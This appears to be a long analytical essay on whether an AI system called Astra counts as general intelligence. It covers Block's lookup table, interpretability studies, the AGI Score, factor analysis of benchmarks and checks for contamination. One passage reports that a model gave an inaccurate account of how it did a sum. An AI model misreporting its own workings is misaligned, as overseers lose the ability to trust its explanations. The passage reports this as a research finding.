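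The three authors also accuse Chen's group of changing the definition of AGI. Capraro's summary, in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), describes the original standard as robustness, generalisation and reliability. They cite Legg and Hutter for this standard, but Legg and Hutter's definition is almost purely behavioural. They also discounted AI's solutions to some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the solutions mostly recombined known techniques and some of the problems were obscure. That example has dated quickly, because OpenAI's proof later that year was on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is hard to call obscure.

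Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature* in April, claims that comparing AI systems with people is unfair. Vannacci argues that intelligence is the best explanation for a person's clever behaviour because nobody has another one, whereas a language model's behaviour can also be explained by the statistical optimisation engineers used to make it predict tokens. Establishing AGI, Vannacci says, would require showing that this known mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does.

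If a complete mechanistic explanation ruled out reasoning, no physical system could reason. Even if neuroscientists one day explained a person's reasoning cell by cell, the person would still be reasoning. The phrase "it predicts tokens" describes what developers trained the network to do, but doesn't specify the computation that training produced. Similarly, natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners reproduce, but this explains very little about how people do long division.

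The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, gives a better reason to judge machines differently from people. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but not once you know that many people have been working hard on imitation apples. This knowledge doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence, but it raises the amount of evidence one should ask for. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, has a related worry, that it is circular to build a system to produce the signs of thought and then use those signs to judge it. The worry is serious for conversation but less so for work that can be checked independently, and Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't.

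### Block's machine and Searle's room

Maudlin also says that a large enough table of stored answers could pass Turing's game. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the fullest version of this argument. Block imagines that programmers have listed every conversation that people could type in an hour, kept the ones in which at least one party's remarks are all sensible, and stored them in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on for the hour.

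This machine would do very well in the imitation game. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every remark beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The man's moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters thought of them. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produced it. He does not require that processing to be like ours, and would call Martians intelligent if they traded with us and wrote for our journals, even if their mental machinery turned out to be very different. He claims only that at least one sort of process disqualifies a system from being intelligent.

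*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) goes much further, arguing that running a program is never enough for understanding. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The man matches symbols to symbols and produces replies that readers outside find perfectly good, but he understands none of them. The usual objection is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Daniel Dennett complained in The New York Review of Books that Searle kept missing this point, since nobody had claimed that the man himself would gain any new powers.

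Who won that argument matters little for judging a claim of general ability. Searle grants that the room answers well, and his conclusion applies to every program, so no discovery about how Astra works would change it. Block's argument is more useful here because its conclusion depends on the mechanism.

### Why nobody can build the table

Block considered the objection that his machine would be too big. He took an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

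(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Storing only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say makes the table smaller, because only the interrogator's fifty sentences add to the number of combinations, but it still needs 10⁷⁵⁰ entries. Cutting the test to Turing's five minutes leaves about four sentences from the interrogator and 10⁶⁰ entries, roughly ten billion for every atom in the Earth.

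McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, made a more careful count. He let the interrogator type up to 85 words at a time, mostly from a vocabulary of 10,000, with a few invented words and some punctuation. That gives about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages per turn, and about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ sequences over fifty turns. (His paper prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which doesn't match his own factors, though it hardly matters at this size.)

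Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. His point about meaning stands, but someone judging Astra has to explain the behaviour of a machine that exists. By Block's figures, storing one twenty-word reply to each possible opening sentence would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ words, and developers train models on trillions of words. A model that converses well on whatever people bring up must therefore be assembling most of its replies from parts it uses in many conversations.

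Lookup is still practical when the questions are few and known in advance. The answers to an exam of 2,500 fixed questions would fit easily on a phone. So Block's worry applies most strongly to the fixed public tests that developers often quote, and evaluators can check for lookup by altering the questions.

Block also suggested a hybrid that combines a smaller table with a bag of tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. McDermott answers that any tricks good enough to shrink the table would no longer be simple. To handle an interrogator who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, a pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name, whereas a program with a slot for the name needs only one. A programmer who adds more slots, and rules for grammar and for keeping track of the topic, is doing serious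 research on language. It is hard to say when the bag of tricks becomes an intelligent system, but it seems sensible to look at how widely the program reuses each part.

I find McDermott's other argument weaker. He says that an automatic procedure could in principle generate the whole table from a computer model of a mind, so that no programmer would need to think of the replies, and that we might then be right to credit the table with whatever mental states the model had.

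 A recording of a thoughtful conversation does no thinking when someone plays it back, though, whatever made the recording.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the ability someone has, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A paralysed person may know the answer to a question but be unable to give it. Noam Chomsky held that people's knowledge of language would let them understand a sentence of any length if boredom, limited memory and death did not prevent it.

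Machines fail for incidental reasons too. A commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked chatbots for a picture of a possum with its body parts labelled. The possum looked fine, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. The commenter blamed a lack of experience of the world. Another, who works on computer vision, blamed the way developers attached the image software to the language model. Asking the model in words where a possum's ears are could help separate these explanations. Astra's result on the unfamiliar games is a clearer case, since a different harness raised its score with no change to its weights.

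Success can mislead just as badly. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) mentions Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof in the early 1900s. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. He worked out, without examining the horse's brain, that Hans had been reacting to tiny movements questioners made when the taps reached the right number.

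The distinction is easy to abuse, because a defender can blame every failure on bad conditions and a sceptic can put every success down to a trick. Either explanation deserves weight only if an experimenter can change the proposed cause. For example, better image software should fix the possum error if poor software caused it, and removing a hidden cue should end the success if the cue was responsible.

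### What researchers have found inside models

On Leiter Reports, several commenters said that language models can only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen. Another replied that interpolation is hard even to define here, since a network's inputs vary in so many ways that nearly every new one lies outside the range of the earlier examples. That commenter preferred to ask whether a model carries out a particular algorithm, and whether interventions confirm that it does.

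Researchers usually begin with a probe, a small program trained to read some fact from the numbers inside a running network. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. So researchers also change the internal numbers and check whether the output changes as it should.

The standard early example is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, even when they removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Probes could read most of the board position from the network's internal numbers. When the researchers changed those numbers to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in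 that position. It was therefore using something like a board, which memorised games alone would not supply.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less favourable result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it learned to do very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, and used a program to search for formulas that fit its answers. The formulas were wrong and varied with the sample of solar systems, whereas a network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law of gravitation should have produced that law. The same paper qualifies the Othello work. Networks trained further to reconstruct the board often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal next moves unchanged, as if they had learned just enough about the board to predict moves.

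This matters for Chen's definition of a world model. The orbit network predicted well in familiar circumstances, but it lacked a consistent law of force, so there is little reason to trust it in unfamiliar ones. However, the network was small and was trained only on orbits, so the result does not show what a large model trained on physics textbooks would do.

Arithmetic is an intermediate case. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts of several language models that do simple sums. They found many units that each respond to a narrow pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and make matching answers somewhat more likely. The models reach the right answer because many of these units favour it. Switching off the units for one pattern reduced accuracy most on the sums that fit that pattern. The models were neither looking up each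 sum nor following the method children learn at school.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced longer chains of internal steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This showed that it had used an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a more direct link from Dallas to Austin working alongside it. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, which is not what the tracing showed. The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so the published cases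 may be clearer than the rest.

### What would count for or against generality

A mechanism is evidence of generality if the same parts serve many kinds of task, and if changing an intermediate step changes the result correctly. The swap from Texas to California is a small example. The evidence would be stronger if researchers found that a system used one representation of, for example, cause and effect in medicine, law and plumbing, and that changing it had the right consequences in all three. Separate machinery for each type of test question would be evidence against generality, especially if it stopped working just outside the range of the training examples. The fact that a system consists of numbers, or that its developers trained it to predict text, is not evidence either way.

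Partial rules are a harder case because people use plenty of them. An adult adding 36 and 59 may round 59 up to 60 and then take one off, relying on smaller sums memorised years ago. Someone can catch a ball without knowing Newton's laws, and Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately before Newton was born. People also give confident but mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision. If general intelligence required running on a few clean laws and reporting one's own workings correctly, humans would not have it.

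Human brains are better at reusing what they have learned. A person who has learned to add on paper can add numbers of any length, notice an implausible total and apply the same care to a tax return. Much of the evidence for this is behavioural, because neuroscientists cannot trace most human reasoning step by step either. It would be unfair to demand a complete account of Astra's mechanism when nobody has one for the human brain.

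For most purposes, varied and unfamiliar tasks are a better test than examining the mechanism, if the evaluator has ruled out memorised answers and hidden cues. Examining the mechanism is worthwhile when a test is too narrow to rule these out, or when people need to know how a system will behave in conditions that nobody can safely test. The studies above all examined models much smaller or older than Astra, so the evidence for or against Astra's generality is still mainly behavioural.

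## Measuring how broad a system's abilities are

Because the evidence about current systems is mainly behavioural, evaluators have to test a wide enough range of behaviour to distinguish broad ability from a few strengths. Psychologists have measured the range of people's mental abilities for more than a century, and AI researchers have borrowed two of their methods. A battery of varied tests shows what a single system can and cannot do. With factor analysis, researchers compare many systems to find which scores rise and fall together.

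### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues, who define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, call a system's total score the "AGI Score". The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which comes from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling the gist of a story, at the bottom.

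Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten broad abilities in the score ten points, split among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), two each for deduction and for working out what other people know, and one each for planning and adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to discover an unstated rule from feedback on each move. GPT-5 scored seven for on-the-spot reasoning, losing the adaptation point and two of the four induction points.

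| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Current affairs and popular culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
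| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mostly for inventing facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, parts of perception and image-making |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Mostly word sounds, rhythm and music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Twelve of the 30 points between the two models come from vision, hearing, and working memory for images and mixed media. The version of GPT-4 in the comparison could not process images or sound.

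The battery is a list of task descriptions with sample questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available. Since there is no fixed set of questions, developers can't easily train for it. But two graders may disagree about how well a system must perform to earn, say, two points out of four. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment was reasonable.

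No score for a model later than GPT-5 seems to have appeared. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which came out in November, used the original figures. The 57% score is for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, rather than for the current state of AI.

### What a total can hide

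Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, blames the arithmetic mean, which lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another. The arithmetic mean is 50. The geometric mean, the square root of 90 × 10, is 30, and the harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/90 + 1/10), is 18. All three belong to one family:

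M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. The lower p is, the more the weakest score counts. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% on this measure and GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. (Fourati's total for GPT-5 is a point higher than the one in the table.)

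A single zero score makes the harmonic mean zero, so GPT-5's harmonic mean is 0%. The geometric mean should be zero too, but Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces each zero with a millionth of the full score. Using a billionth instead would have given about 8%. Nobody can measure the difference between a millionth and a billionth of an adult's memory, so the 16% means very little.

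Strict means also exaggerate small changes. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30% and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, but its harmonic mean would rise from 0 to about 50%. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get about 38% on Fourati's measure. A reader could not tell from that score alone how capable the system was, or from its arithmetic mean of 90% what it lacked.

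The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores six out of ten for hearing, but Fourati shows that this falls to almost zero if one takes the geometric mean of the parts, because GPT-5 scored zero on rhythm and music. If the abilities are divided finely enough, nearly everyone scores zero on at least one.

### Objections to using human tests

A test designed for people may measure something different in a machine. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives an example from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns. (Khoja also co-authored the AGI Score.) The best models did worse than most people when shown the pictures, but they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when the same problems were described in words. GPT-5 therefore probably lost some of its reasoning points because of poor vision. Poor vision also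 lowered its scores for working memory and speed, so the ten scores are less independent than they look.

Workarounds can cause the opposite error by hiding a weakness. For example, a very long context window can stand in for long-term memory, and a search engine for reliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and test narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one is less likely to hide a weakness in another.

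The choice of abilities is also open to question. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* cites a standard list of 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out bodily skills because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses the same theory but includes sensory and motor abilities in its generality score. Mental and bodily skills are hard to separate consistently, and even the AGI Score includes the speed of moving a mouse pointer.

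Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable, but say they chose equal ones to reward breadth. The weighting affects GPT-5's score less than one might expect, since the score would be 63% without vision, hearing and speed. The researchers also concede that their examples are all in English and tied to particular cultures, and that a score of 100% represents mastery of everything in the battery, a higher standard than having a degree.

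According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a strength of the battery is that its structure comes from an existing theory, so nobody can quietly drop the abilities on which a system scores poorly. But the battery measures breadth as coverage of ten domains, and a system could do well in all of them and still be unable to use what it knows in new conditions.

### The general factor

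In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, explained this. Factor analysis estimates how much of the variation in scores a single factor could account for. The table gives made-up percentage scores for five AI systems.

| System | Maths | Law | Coding | Spatial puzzles |
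|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 40 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 50 | 6 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 60 | 4 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 70 | 10 |

An analyst first rescales the test scores to the same average and spread, then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation between maths and law is 0.9, and the lowest, between law and spatial puzzles, is 0.7.

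Next, the analyst looks for the weighted sum of the four tests that varies most from system to system. After rescaling, each test has one unit of variance, which makes four units in all. The best weighted sum gives the tests roughly equal weights and accounts for 3.5 units, or 88%. System E scores highest on it and system A lowest. (Statisticians call this version principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper also separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each.)

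Even the best of these systems solves only one in ten spatial puzzles. The puzzles still fit the general factor exactly as well as law does, because the analysis uses only the differences between systems. A strong general factor can therefore exist even when every system shares a major weakness.

### Factor analyses of language models

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), they found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. The usual figure for people is 40 to 60%. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor "achievement" because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they saw little evidence that the models could reason about new problems.

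Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, examined whether the factor had changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the entries were missing. His main analysis therefore covers 19 models and five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variance.

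Part of that 90% comes from mixing old and new models. Later models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time, the figure fell to 77%. He also found that the factor accounted for 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers began to train some models for long chains of reasoning and others for code.

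Seven models is a very small sample, and benchmark ceilings could also explain the weaker correlations. By 2024, models were nearing the maximum score on some of the older benchmarks. When scores bunch together at the top, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences and correlations fall, whether or not the models have become more specialised. Krakauer's lowest figure, 64% for the period after September 2024, comes from only four models on four benchmarks, and he accepts that he cannot confirm a second factor.

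Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. He takes this as evidence of trade-offs, for example between knowledge and programming. But after subtracting a system's overall level, any system above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five equally weighted tests, pure noise would give an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The remaining positive correlation of 0.59 between competition mathematics and advanced science is more interesting because the subtraction would not produce it.

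### Why a common factor need not be one ability

Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, seats and stereos. Ratings of the three would correlate across cars, and one factor might account for most of the variation, even though they are separate parts. Similarly, a developer with more money can train a larger model on more text, and the model will be better at both law and programming whether or not the two abilities share any mechanisms. Developers also train on overlapping collections of web text and aim for the same benchmarks. Even if every language model were a bundle of narrow abilities, richer developers' models would still beat poorer developers' models at nearly everything, and the general factor would be strong.

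Psychologists have a similar dispute over what explains g, the general factor in people's test scores. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Others think that developing one ability helps develop others, as reading improves vocabulary. A general factor is compatible with all three accounts.

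The factor also describes a group of systems, not any one of them. Krakauer suggests that as AI progresses towards AGI, one factor should account for a growing share of the variation in scores. But if every system scored 100% on every test, there would be no variation, and the factor would disappear. To find out whether a particular model uses a shared ability across tasks, researchers have to experiment on that model. Besides altering its internal numbers, they could train it further on one kind of task and see whether it improves at unrelated ones.

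In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue against looking for a single underlying ability. They distinguish three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: that a system should do well at many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent the rest (stability), and that success comes from a real property called intelligence (realism). They keep only generality, which they define as average performance over a stated range of tasks.

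They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three games and succeeds. The second assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails because the games make incompatible demands. The example assumes its conclusion by stipulating that no such athletic ability exists. In reality, people who are good at one ball game often pick up others faster.

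Their data are not decisive either. They found that models with higher scores on the ARC puzzles did not always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. But a model can be good at puzzles without writing the answers users like best. Their definition is still useful because an evaluator can measure average performance without first determining what causes it.

### Whether unevenness counts against generality

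Researchers call an ability profile "jagged" when it combines great strengths with severe weaknesses. GPT-5's profile is clearly jagged, with ten points for mathematics and none for memory storage. Astra's profile looks jagged too, since the AGI Society's list of results shows a much higher score in research mathematics than on AutomationBench, but nobody can tell how uneven it is without human scores on both tests.

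Exceptional ability in one area does not make a system less general. If a person with ordinary abilities learned to play chess like Magnus Carlsen, their abilities would become less even but no less general. The AGI Score accounts for this by giving ten points for mathematics at the level of an educated adult and no extra points for going beyond it.

Gaps in a system's abilities are harder to judge, because people have gaps too. If g accounts for about half of the variation in people's scores, the rest comes from particular strengths and weaknesses, and from chance. But most of this variation is between people who can all do the task to some extent. Many educated adults are bad at remembering names, but GPT-5's zero for memory storage corresponds to being unable to retain anything new, which in a person is a severe disability.

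Khoja and Hiscott compare intelligence to an engine and suggest that a system is only as strong as its weakest part. This is true of work that needs every part, but much work doesn't. A blind mathematician can prove theorems, and legal software doesn't need a sense of rhythm. How much a gap matters depends on how many tasks need the missing ability and whether something else can replace it. Memory storage is a serious gap on both counts, since Hendrycks and colleagues think that long context windows cannot replace it in work that takes days or weeks.

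Dhar and colleagues are more concerned with systems that fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones. Suppose two systems each solve 50 problems out of 100, one solving the 50 easiest and the other a scattering of easy and hard ones. Their averages are the same, but only the first system's failures are predictable. Following earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo, Dhar and colleagues plot success against difficulty, measure how widely a system's successes spread along the difficulty scale, and define its generality as 1 divided by that spread. This works only for systems with similar overall success. A system that could solve only the most trivial problems would have a tiny spread, so it would be rated more general than one that solved everything up to doctoral level.

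The measure also needs a scale of difficulty, and the human scale may not suit machines. GPT-4 got no points for questions about letters, such as which letter is missing from "do_r". Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this partly to its trouble with text below the level of tokens, which isn't a problem for a child who can see the letters. GPT-5 earned the point that GPT-4 missed. A failure like GPT-4's is better evidence of how a system receives its input than of how broad its abilities are. Many trivial failures with no common cause would be better evidence that a system is a collection of narrow abilities. Such failures would also be a nuisance to users whatever their cause, because people normally decide what to trust someone with from what that person has already done. This works badly with a system that can prove a theorem and then misread a clock.

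## Checking whether high scores come from memory or shortcuts

A high score is evidence of an ability only if the system needed that ability to earn it. A student can get full marks in an algebra exam by memorising a leaked answer sheet, or by noticing that the longest option is usually right. AI systems can do much the same, so anyone judging a claim about Astra should ask what the evaluators did to rule out memorisation and shortcuts.

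### Searching the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without dishonesty, because people post popular tests and discuss the answers online, and developers collect those pages along with the rest of the web. To check for it, a developer can search the training text for long runs of words that also appear in a test question, then compare the model's scores on questions with and without a match. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words when it checked GPT-3 in 2020. The comparison is necessary because a model may retain nothing from a question that appeared once among trillions of words. The search misses paraphrases and translations.

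Outsiders usually can't search a leading model's training data, but they can check its output for signs that it trained on a test. One method is to give the model the first half of a question and see whether it continues with the exact wording of the second half. The test's makers can also put a long random string, called a canary, in every copy of the test. Developers can then filter pages containing the string out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on one of those pages. Even if neither method finds anything, the model may still remember answers to questions it can't recite.

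*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how, when a whole field uses the same test, researchers keep the training methods that raise its score and drop the others. After a few years the methods suit that test unusually well, even if no model has read any of its questions. Searching the training data can't reveal this subtler problem, so the paper advises test makers to hold some questions back.

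### Writing new questions

A stronger check is to write new questions after the model's training has ended, matching the old ones in subject, format and difficulty. Suppose a model answers 90% of 200 public questions correctly, but only 78% of 200 matched new ones. The gap is 12 percentage points. Another 200 questions of each kind would have given slightly different scores, and the standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary for that reason:

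√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) ≈ 0.036

The standard error of the gap is 3.6 points, and the gap is more than three times that. If the model were equally good at both kinds of question, a gap this large would occur about once in a thousand comparisons. The true gap is probably between 5 and 19 points.

The model may have scored 12 points higher on the public questions because it remembered some of the answers. If it can work out 78% of such questions by itself, it would have to remember the answers to about 55% of the rest (12 points out of 22) to reach 90%. But the new questions may also be harder. To find out, an evaluator can give both sets to people who have seen neither. If their scores also fall by about 12 points on the new questions, the difference in difficulty is enough to explain the gap.

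The remaining 78% shows that the model isn't merely reciting, because it correctly answered 156 questions that it can't have memorised. If the questions had four options each, though, a model that knew 71% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 78%. Matched questions also resemble the old ones by design, and the developers may have trained the model on thousands like them. The score therefore shows an ability to answer questions of this kind, which is much less than general intelligence. If the system could search the web during the test, the score doesn't show even that ability, because someone may have posted the new questions by then.

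In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for GSM8K, a popular set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems published in 2021. They wrote a matched set, GSM1K, and kept it private. Several models did clearly worse on GSM1K, while the strongest models of the time did about as well on both sets. Because the sets are matched, this is a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's test of Astra on old and recent software flaws.

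### Altering familiar questions

Writing good new questions is slow, so researchers often alter old ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. A computer filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 questions that need the same steps as the originals. The paper also includes harder versions with extra conditions, such as a discount on large phone bills, and versions with a remark that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models tested.

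| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

One question includes an irrelevant remark about size. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

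Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating steps from their training data without reasoning. The results with new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o lost a tenth of a point, and o1-preview did slightly better with two extra conditions than with none. The irrelevant remarks exposed a real weakness, though a child who has learned to use every number in a school problem might also subtract the small kiwis. The researchers did not test any pupils to support their claim that changing the names would not affect a pupil with genuine understanding.

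*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test with new names and numbers on 20 of the smaller models. Only eight had a change in accuracy that chance could not easily explain. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. One model, Phi-2, stopped losing accuracy when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. It could work out which sums to do but had trouble calculating large ones. Długosz and colleagues found only two models whose losses they could explain solely by patterns learned in training.

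Nearly all of the 25 original models did worse on the altered questions, though few of the individual drops were significant. This pattern may not show a real effect, because every model faced the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the altered versions, all the models' scores would have moved in the same direction. The published results also seem to contain a copying error. Two versions of Llama 3 8B have identical scores on the altered questions, although one scored 61% and the other 74% on the originals.

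Newer models still score slightly lower on altered questions. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) corrected the templates and translated them into 15 languages. One faulty question, for example, asked how much more likely one dice result was than another, without saying whether the answer should be a ratio or a difference. Averaged over models and languages, accuracy was 3.14 points lower on the altered questions. In English the drop was 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 4.0, so there may be no drop in English. Better models did not lose less than weaker ones, but the study covered only open models and none of the leading systems.

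Irrelevant information lowers strong models' scores less than it used to, at least on formal logic problems. When *QMFOL* (2026) added 20 irrelevant rules, GPT-5.4's score fell from 98.1% to 96.4% when it could reason at length before answering, but from 68.1% to 54.7% when it could not. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open models handled 32 irrelevant rules and some handled 128, though one fell to 65% at 64. Messier material can still lower scores. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that an unrelated chat history cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score on a range of tasks by about a fifth, to 56.9%.

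Another way to alter a test is to change the rules of a familiar task. In base nine, for instance, 36 + 25 is 62, because one carries at nine instead of ten. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base ten and much worse in base nine, though still far better than chance. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) redefines the arithmetic signs for each question in GSM8K. A plus sign might mean "add the numbers, then subtract two", so that 5 + 3 is 6. The rule is simple, but a model that only remembers sums will get it wrong. People who can add also make more mistakes in base nine, however, so a lower score alone doesn't show that a model can't add. It is more useful to compare the drop in the model's score with the drop for people who have had the same explanation and enough time.

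### Making a familiar puzzle longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, drew the even stronger conclusion that models trained to reason at length before answering had a fundamental difficulty with planning and with carrying out logical steps. One of its tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. They did well with a few disks, but beyond a certain number their accuracy fell to zero. They also produced less reasoning text on the puzzles they could not solve, when one might expect more.

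*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the Tower of Hanoi test measured how long a list a model could write. Solving the puzzle with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, and a system that got each move right 99.99% of the time would complete that list without an error only about 4% of the time. Several of the same models did very well when asked instead for a short program that prints the moves. This second test was preliminary, and the Tower of Hanoi was a poor choice for it because the standard program is in many textbooks and the models could have remembered it.

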